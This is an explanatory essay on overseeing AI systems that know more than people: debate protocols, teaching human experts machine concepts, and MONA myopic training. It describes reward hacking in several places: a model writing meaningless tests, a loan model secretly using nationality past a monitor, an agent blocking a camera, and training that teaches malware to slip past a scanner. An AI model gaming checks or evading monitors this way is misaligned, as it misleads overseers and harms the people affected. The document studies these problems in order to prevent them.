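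Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has been able to factor it, although a quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself. In a slightly tidied version, a dishonest debater wants to show that it has no such factors. If it had any, at least one would be no larger than its square root. The debater picks a number X below the square root and claims that there is no factor below X and none from X up to the square root. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could also factor the number. They can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest argument.

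A judge in this case could notice that the honest argument rests on a much easier calculation. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A debater builds one by picking a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assume the claim, use it to support their answer, and then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

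Checking steps at random is unlikely to find an error when only a few steps are wrong. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. If 300 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search or whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong.

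Debate is hardest to use when the AI has a concept that the judge lacks. An expert can often reach a conclusion in a few steps by using an idea they trust from experience. To convince a layperson, they have to replace that idea with a long argument in simpler terms. One of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps before the debaters had written out half of it. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure of them all. At 96% per step, that falls to 29%. The expert may also be unable to find an error in the long version, because it does not follow the way they think.

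Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, is one of several proposed ways to deal with obfuscated arguments. Debaters write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. This lets an honest debater win efficiently, but the method works for fewer problems because the full argument must be short enough to write down.

Prover–estimator debate keeps the small steps but changes who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find one, the estimator wins. With RSA-2048, the estimator could give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a 50% chance, and the prover could object only if it knew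 where the factor lies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused a mistake in the main theorem that the researchers have since corrected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies the stability condition with an existing measure in complexity theory.

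To see why stability matters, suppose a true conclusion needs all of 100 independent claims to hold. If the estimator gives each claim a 99% chance, it gives the conclusion only a 37% chance. The prover knows that every claim is true, but may be unable to prove that the estimator is off by one percentage point on each. If the conclusion needed at least 60 of the claims to hold, it would still be about 99% likely even if the estimator gave each claim only a 70% chance.

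When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim, even if it is true. An overseer who used it to approve actions would be safe from obfuscated errors but would refuse some brilliant actions. The guarantees also assume that training finds strategies close to the best ones and that people can answer the smallest questions correctly. The prover may have no stable argument for a shoulder hit whose value depends on a feeling for the whole board, if the argument must end in questions that a person without that feeling could answer.

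## Teaching the evaluator the missing concept

A debate has to end in questions the judge can already answer. If the judge lacks the concept behind a move, someone could instead try to teach it to them, and they could then judge the move with less help.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates the problem with two overlapping circles in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*. H contains what people know and M contains what machines know, in a loose sense of "know". *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives evidence of the overlap. It reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Kim puts AlphaGo's move 37 in the part of M outside H. That may overstate how unfamiliar the move was to people, since at least one professional had played in a similar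 spirit before.

Kim compares machine concepts to the Korean word *jeong*, which means an affection that is a little more than liking and less than love, and that grows only with time. A foreigner can learn what it means, but has to learn a good deal about Korean culture first. Kim wants people to learn machine concepts in the same way.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with chess. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, z, which has 16,384 entries in the layer they studied most. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this layer, meaning a list v of 16,384 weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

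They did not know in advance which concepts to look for, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, its search compares many possible continuations and prefers one. If it prefers that line because of some concept, the concept should be stronger along that line than along the rejected ones. They therefore looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. (A list of zeros satisfies the formula as written, so a working version must also require something like a minimum gap.)

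One comparison is not enough to identify a concept. Suppose the layer had only three numbers, and the chosen line gave (2, 5, 1) while a rejected line gave (2, 3, 4). AlphaZero might have chosen its line because the second number was higher or because the third was lower. If another rejected line gave (2, 4, 0), the lower third number could not explain the choice, because this rejected line's third number was lower still. This is why Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with many rejected ones.

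In tests on concepts that people had already labelled, the inequality held in 99% of new positions for simple concepts about pieces and in 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. So the method can find real concepts, though with some noise.

The researchers filtered the candidates by testing whether they could be taught, which removed 97.6% of them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

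The researchers next filtered for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

This is a reasonable way to look for unfamiliar ideas, but it doesn't show that no human has had them. Players may understand an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies. The teaching filter also favours ideas that a similar network learns quickly, which may not be the ones people learn easily.

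### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, all of whom have won world titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off, whereas without that pawn move White would be lost. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. They solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying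 and two of four afterwards.

The journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the scores.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for whole-puzzle changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11. The gain is still more than two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

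It is much less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the answers may only have primed the grandmasters to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A player who picks at random among four plausible moves, one of them correct, is right 25% of the time. If the player learns only that the two most natural moves are always wrong, that rises to 50%, an increase slightly larger than the grandmasters' whole gain.

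A control group of grandmasters who studied one concept and then solved puzzles for another could have separated these explanations. The researchers made a similar comparison for the network, by training it on random positions, but not for people.

Some results may also understate how much the grandmasters learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

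Schut and colleagues had trouble describing the concepts. They describe the one behind the bishop move as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, and concede that it may not be clear what its puzzles have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they did so from examples, much as players seem to have learned what is good about move 37.

### What Go players learned

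Go provides evidence from far more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each decision, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and became associated with better decisions.

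The timing suggests that players learned by using the programs. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a study by Choi and colleagues of the quality of players' moves. Quality stayed fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017, about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. The gain then passed half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

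The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the free program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is some of the best evidence that access caused the improvement, although military service may have affected their practice in other ways.

None of this shows that players understand the new moves. A program judged the quality of play, so a player who memorised openings that a program rates highly would score better without understanding them. Copying a program's move that no human had played would also count as novelty. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's, and suggests that people copy and keep machine solutions. One amateur has described opening variations that disappeared at his level because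 people heard they were bad, although he and his opponents couldn't have said why.

KataGo's developer thinks Go programs probably helped players more by giving them quick, consistent feedback on their mistakes as they practised than by changing strategy. A small opening advantage matters a lot between two programs but much less between people, who go on to make larger errors.

Some machine ideas are easier to put into words. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and his colleagues needed months to understand one of the strange gravitational-wave detector designs, which sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. They concluded that the design probably relied on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. The people studying the design lacked the concept, but it was already in the literature,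 like the idea behind AlphaGo's move 167.

### New words for machine concepts

If no suitable word exists, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words both for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want machines to learn. A long description might also convey the concept, but a word is easier to combine with other ideas, as "house" is in "houseboat".

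A new word can also prevent a misunderstanding. In 2017 OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think an unfamiliar label would have reminded people that what the unit tracks probably differs from what they mean by sentiment.

They tested the idea on Gemma, an open language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using pairs of better and worse responses. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaved as before on prompts without the word.

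In two of their three tests, the researchers taught the model something people wanted. One new word made it much better at writing responses of a requested length. Another made its answers more varied. The ordinary model nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so it had about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number even after 100 guesses. Random guessing would have found it 69% of the time within ten guesses. With the new word, the model needed far fewer guesses.

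In the third test, the researchers tried to convey a concept from machine to person instead of the reverse. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to stand for Gemma's notion of a good response. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, the model wrote one in effusive language. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely good" responses 3.8 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2, a modest difference.

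This shows that Gemma gives high scores to rich language and low scores to refusals. That is useful to know about a system that scores other systems' work, but people already have the concepts of rich language and refusal. The tests included no human learners, so nobody knows whether such a word would help a person acquire a concept they lack.

### Models that teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should teach the user. It would track what the user understands over a long conversation and choose explanations and exercises to suit. For example, a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positions would get puzzles just beyond what they could solve alone. The paper reports no experiments.

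To test whether the lessons worked, researchers can ask the learner to predict whether the machine's concept applies to new cases. They then compare the predictions with the machine's answers. If they can't get those answers directly, they can check whether the learner does better at some task, for example whether a chess player's rating rises.

For an evaluator, these two tests are very different. The first shows only whether the lesson got across, so someone who had perfectly learned a false concept would get a perfect score. The grandmasters' scores have the same weakness, because the correct answer to each puzzle was by definition AlphaZero's move. If the researchers had secretly replaced AlphaZero with a program with a bad habit, and the grandmasters had picked up the habit, their scores would have risen in the same way.

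In chess this hardly matters, because people have good independent evidence that AlphaZero's moves are strong. Researchers could check a single lesson by teaching it to a copy of a weaker program and seeing whether the copy wins more games. Over enough games, this would reveal a lesson that made play worse.

### True lessons and false ones

Outside games, the evaluator may have to rely on the AI to teach the concept as well as propose the action. In the earlier example of a thousand invented proposals, an evaluator who has learned the true concept, and so rejects only 10% of the brilliant actions, approves 844 actions, of which 34 (4%) are bad. If the AI instead teaches a false concept that makes its errors look as good as its brilliant actions, the evaluator approves 900 actions, of which 90 (10%) are bad, the same percentage as if the evaluator had approved every proposal.

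Both evaluators approve 810 brilliant actions that they would mostly have rejected before the lesson, and both can give reasons for their decisions. The two lessons may feel equally enlightening, and the false one may even feel better. An audience member at Kim's talk asked how people could avoid replacing new concepts with simpler versions that are easier to grasp, and gave the example of p-values, which people constantly misread as confirming a hypothesis. Kim had no answer, except that researchers should study people as much as machines. If training rewards an AI when its pupils feel that they understand, the training favours such simple versions whether or not they are true.

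A learner can guard against a false lesson if it has consequences they can check for themselves. The eleventh-century observer could test the lesson about squeezed air with a bellows, and then use it to judge sketches of air conditioners. Lying to such a learner is risky because an everyday test could expose the lie.

A false concept can agree with the true one in every case the learner can check and differ only in the cases that matter. For example, the observer's experiment with the bellows doesn't help decide whether the gas inside the machine is poisonous. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the same problem with a reporter that answers correctly whenever people could detect a wrong answer.

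It helps if the learner chooses the test cases after the lesson, so that the teacher can't prepare for them. It may also help to take the concepts from the AI's internal calculations, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, because this leaves much less room for a misleading explanation than asking the AI does. However, they assumed that a concept is a single direction in the network's activations, which may be wrong, and a plan may depend on several concepts at once.

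Kim and colleagues accept that their conversational method is less suitable for high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive. They suggest questioning a model while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations, and comparing its explanations with the observed effects. Nobody has shown that this would catch a false lesson, and models often have little insight into why they behave as they do.

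Kim chose chess because ratings show that the machine is better than people, tournaments show which people are best placed to learn from it, and researchers can quiz the learners afterwards. Most fields lack these advantages. In medicine, good doctors disagree, and it may not be obvious that a machine is better than all of them. If the AI Clinician had taught doctors its reasons for recommending less fluid for sepsis patients, they might have learned something important or something false, and they could not have told which from the hospital records.

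Teaching is also slow. According to Kim, coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching players at this level one new thing. She doesn't expect people to ever learn all of M, and thinks some of it may be beyond human intelligence, so people will have to choose which concepts to learn. Another audience member pointed out that some of the concepts they leave out could be very important for safety, and asked why researchers don't restrict what machines know instead.

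## Limiting the AI to actions the overseer can foresee

Restricting what a machine knows would also sacrifice the benefits of that knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues propose a narrower restriction called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The system may know things that people don't, but its training rewards a step only if the overseer expects it to help. Training therefore doesn't encourage steps whose merit the overseer can't see, whether they are brilliant, mistaken or harmful. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained this way. Amplified oversight tries to expand the range of strategies that experts can understand, while MONA tries to keep the system within that range.

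Paul Christiano had the basic idea in 2014, when he described approval-directed agents. Such an agent does whatever its overseer would rate most highly after long thought, unlike an ordinary agent, which does whatever it expects to produce the best results. David Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers behind MONA, said in a podcast interview with Filan (2025) that Christiano's post already contained many of the relevant ideas. Lindner's team worked out how to train language models this way and measured the effects.

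### Reward now, reward later and approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a system towards the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Here s is the current situation, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that situation, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps. E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. Because of the part in brackets, the system can learn an action that earns nothing now but leads to a reward later, including one that prepares a hack.

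A myopic objective drops the part in brackets and keeps only r(s, a). The system then has no reason to prepare anything, good or bad, which makes it safer but often useless. MONA therefore adds a second reward:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is the reward the action brings immediately. The overseer now judges the action's long-term value by giving an approval rᴬ, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without looking at what happens next.

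Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in the camera world has two steps left. It can push a box towards the hole, which will earn 1 point on the next step, or in front of the camera, which will earn 2 points because the agent can then score twice. Neither push earns anything immediately. The overseer gives an approval of 0.9 to the push towards the hole and 0.2 to the push in front of the camera, because that one looks odd. The overseer gives no approval on the second step.

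| Objective | Towards the hole | In front of the camera | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now and later | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Block the camera |
| Reward now | 0 | 0 | Do either |
| Reward now and later, plus approval | 0 + 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0 + 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | Block the camera |
| Reward now, plus approval (MONA) | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | Do the task |

The overseer in this example doesn't know that blocking the camera leads to a hack, and only has to like it less than the ordinary push. Approval alone is not enough, because the agent will still take an action the overseer dislikes if it leads to a large enough reward later. According to Lindner, "process supervision" today usually means the method in the third row, which scores each step but still optimises the total.

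### What Theorem 3.1 assumes

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They draw a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it influences, for example from an action to the situation it produces, and from that situation to a reward. An agent has a control incentive on something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the objective counts for that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later situation and reward lies on such a chain. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action, so the agent has control incentives only on the situation its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

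The proof takes a few lines because the diagram already contains the important assumption that approval does not depend on anything that happens after the action. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, so it can gain by making an overseer wrongly believe that an action will turn out well.

The theorem covers only the incentives that this training creates. A system could have acquired long-term goals elsewhere, such as in an earlier stage of training, and could pursue them even though MONA gives it no incentive to. It could also set up a hack by accident, if a step that looks good for other reasons happens to prepare one. Farquhar and colleagues admit that, because of this possibility, they cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. They think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than hacks the system searches for, which is plausible but not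 part of the theorem.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher reward. In one constructed decision problem, an agent that optimises over a single step earns 91 points, the maximum, while an agent that optimises over two steps earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

### Tests, loans and a camera

In the main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both training methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

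For the programming task, in which a model writes tests and then a program to pass them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on 649 short Python problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests, which another copy of the model scored. The reward gave ten times as much weight to the share of those tests the program passed as to that score, and subtracted 0.002 points for each character of code.

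After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a model that wrote tests that checked almost nothing. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, on an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. This saved 0.016 points because "return A" is eight characters shorter than "return sorted(A)". The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorts the list. On average over ten runs, MONA earned a lower measured reward than ordinary training but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

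Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the model that scored the tests probably preferred thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that looked at correctness alone. So MONA's success here seems to depend on a scorer that slightly preferred the better tests, and perhaps on the model's initial habits. A human overseer would probably have a similar preference, since ten identical tests look strange even to someone who doesn't know what is wrong with them. But an overseer's sense of what looks strange can be mistaken, as it was with AlphaGo's slack moves, and MONA would train the model on those mistakes too.

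In the loan task, the same model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, comparing the applicant's income and expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality gave it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs of each method, the MONA models reached roughly this limit and the ordinary ones exceeded it. Neither kind triggered the monitor much. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary models' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA models' scores stayed about the same.

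The monitor may not have taught the ordinary model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The camera world is a four-by-four grid with two boxes. An agent has 50 steps, gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points per step. The camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can score more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. The researchers calculated how well an agent with the intended behaviour would do from each position, and used that as the approval. A one-step agent then did the task as intended, while agents that optimised over more steps increasingly learned to block the camera.

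To imitate a less reliable overseer, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The one-step agent then did the task less consistently. Even with large errors, they could find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent did well without hacking, but they found it because they could see when the agent hacked. A developer who can't see this would have to guess. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, though they hacked less than agents given approval with large errors.

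The contrast was just as clear when Farquhar and colleagues trained a neural network in place of the exact calculation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and showed the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time after ordinary training, compared with 0% and 99.9% after MONA. MONA can also remove hacking that an agent has already learned, since it stopped an agent that always hacked in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

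These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it is meant to remove. They provide little evidence about how much performance it loses, because none of these settings contained a good strategy that the overseer failed to understand, and everything unexpected that the ordinary agent found was a hack.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer might want to check what an action leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and based the summary's approval on the result. The model in training could no longer cooperate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries that made the frozen copy's decisions depend on nationality.

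This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that chatbots misled customers less when evaluators saw simulated outcomes. Both findings can be right, because they concern different hacks. When evaluators see the outcome, a system has a harder time winning approval with a false claim in a single conversation, but it is also rewarded for steering the outcome over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and to use other means, such as amplified oversight, against false claims.

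There are many options between pure foresight and pure results. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | They reject any plan they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the AI carries on | They reject plans whose merit they can't see |
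| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The AI can nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The AI can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality and scores the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

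Filan saw a problem in the middle of this range, where the overseer can foresee a plan's good result but not how the plan achieves it. For example, an overseer might correctly expect a company structure proposed by an AI to be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from something they would object to. An overseer who doesn't notice that a plan leads to a high reward won't approve it for that reason, and one who sees that the reward comes from something bad will disapprove. Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection in 2020, that a system can win approval in advance for a future that only looks good.

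Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly with a prediction market, but found it hard to think of other realistic cases. Such cases seem easier to find when the overseer lacks a concept. For example, Yudkowsky's eleventh-century observer could see several air conditioners work and correctly predict that the next one will cool the house, but still not foresee that it leaks a poisonous gas.

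### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged with the penalty for each character of code. They argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to notice than multi-step ones, because the system has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less chance to reach a situation that people have never seen.

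Developers mostly train chatbots on the value of a single reply, which Lindner said is already a kind of MONA. Under MONA, training still favors steps that the overseer mistakenly rates highly. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, were therefore facing a kind of hack that MONA does not prevent.

Much depends on the length of a step. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which the overseer can't recover. A developer might let a research agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is sound, rather than let it work for a day and judge the final result. In a version of the camera world where the agent needed more boxes to block the view, a longer horizon remained safe. But a developer usually doesn't know how many steps the simplest hack would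 take.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought developers could still find most hacks and correct the reward before serious harm occurred. They expect this to stop working, partly because training against a monitor can teach a system to get past it. In their example, an agent earns money by sending malicious software, which a scanner would probably catch. If its developers then trained it against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it might learn to compress the software so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing a file unless the overseer saw some use in it.

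### How much capability is lost

An overseer can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the approval for a step equals the result the overseer could expect if they finished the task themselves from there. The agent then learns to take the step that would work best if the overseer took over afterwards, and it does at least as well as the overseer on the measured reward. An agent that imitated the overseer perfectly could only equal them. But an agent trained this way will still undervalue a step whose benefit depends on follow-up moves that the overseer would not find.

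Lindner expects that a system trained with MONA could become much better than people at research, because he finds it far easier to judge a research proposal than to write one. This expectation depends on whether checking a solution is easier than finding one, a question on which Christiano and Wentworth disagree.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that move 37 was beyond an overseer's ability to judge. He thought that a 5-dan amateur would have rated it poorly but that a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly. The commentators' first reactions are evidence against this. Their later opinion relied on the program's wins, and an approval based on those wins would no longer be independent of results. Filan's better examples are openings that people had dismissed until they saw the next ten or so moves. An assistant program that showed those moves might let an ordinary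 overseer approve the opening in advance.

He suggested testing this by training a Go program with approval from a program of 5-dan amateur strength, to see how far the trained program could surpass it. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it with open-source software. The test resembles the Go experiment suggested earlier for approval training, but it would also measure exactly how much the restriction reduces performance.

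Help from AI could make the restriction less limiting, but the kind of help matters. Suppose the new agent replaces the overseer after each round of training, and the result it could expect to achieve becomes the approval for the next round. Each round then adds one step of foresight. This is an old algorithm called policy iteration. In small problems like the camera world, it ends with the behaviour that gets the highest measured reward, which in that world is blocking the camera. So assistants that only forecast the reward more accurately eventually bring the hacks back. Assistants that help a person see why a step is good or bad don't do this, provided their explanations are honest.

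A simple calculation shows when the restriction is worth its cost. Suppose ordinary training finds strategies that nobody understands, and a fraction q of them are bad. Compared with the best strategy that people do understand, a good one gains G and a bad one loses L. Using them pays on average only if

q < G / (G + L).

In Go, a bad strategy loses about as much as a good one gains, so unfamiliar strategies are worth allowing if more than half of them are good. If a bad strategy does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, they are worth allowing only if fewer than about 0.1% are bad. By the 3/n rule, establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 such strategies without a failure, and the overseer must be able to recognise a failure.

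If AI assistance lets the overseer approve half of the good strategies and only 1% of the bad ones, using the approved strategies is worth the risk when q is below about 4.8%. That is nearly 50 times the previous limit, although rejecting the other good strategies still loses half the benefit of novelty. If persuasive explanations lead the overseer to approve half of the bad strategies too, the limit falls back to 0.1%.

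Heath made a first attempt to measure the effect of imperfect approval. He replaced the perfect overseer of the camera world with simple statistical models trained on recorded behaviour to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or a hack. In his best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from a single run. The low score may reflect too little training, so it doesn't show whether hacking would return if the agent were trained for longer.

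### Whether developers would pay the price

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the system it produces could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

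Lindner thought that MONA might save some computing in training because it doesn't pass rewards back through many steps, but that producing the approval would probably more than cancel this saving. In some experiments the agents also learned from less data, because rewards for good first steps led them to explore from better starting points. He said in 2025 that the team had hoped to show the method working in realistic settings but had not managed to, so its cost for a commercial agent remained unknown.

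A customer who can see the quality of the work might prefer the MONA system to one that writes a program that returns lists unsorted. But the ordinary agent will look better on the measure used to train it, since it optimises total reward and MONA does not. A lender comparing the two loan models would see an accuracy of about 70% for MONA and a higher figure for the model that secretly used nationality. Competition therefore favours MONA least where failures are hard to see, which is where its advantage is greatest.

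Farquhar and colleagues suggest a limited use that might be easier to accept, in cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. A lender who could be fined for discrimination might also accept 70%, as long as a regulator could detect what the lender's own monitor had missed. The researchers detected discrimination by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications, and a regulator could do the same. But a regulator who lacked the concept behind the hack would not know what to change.
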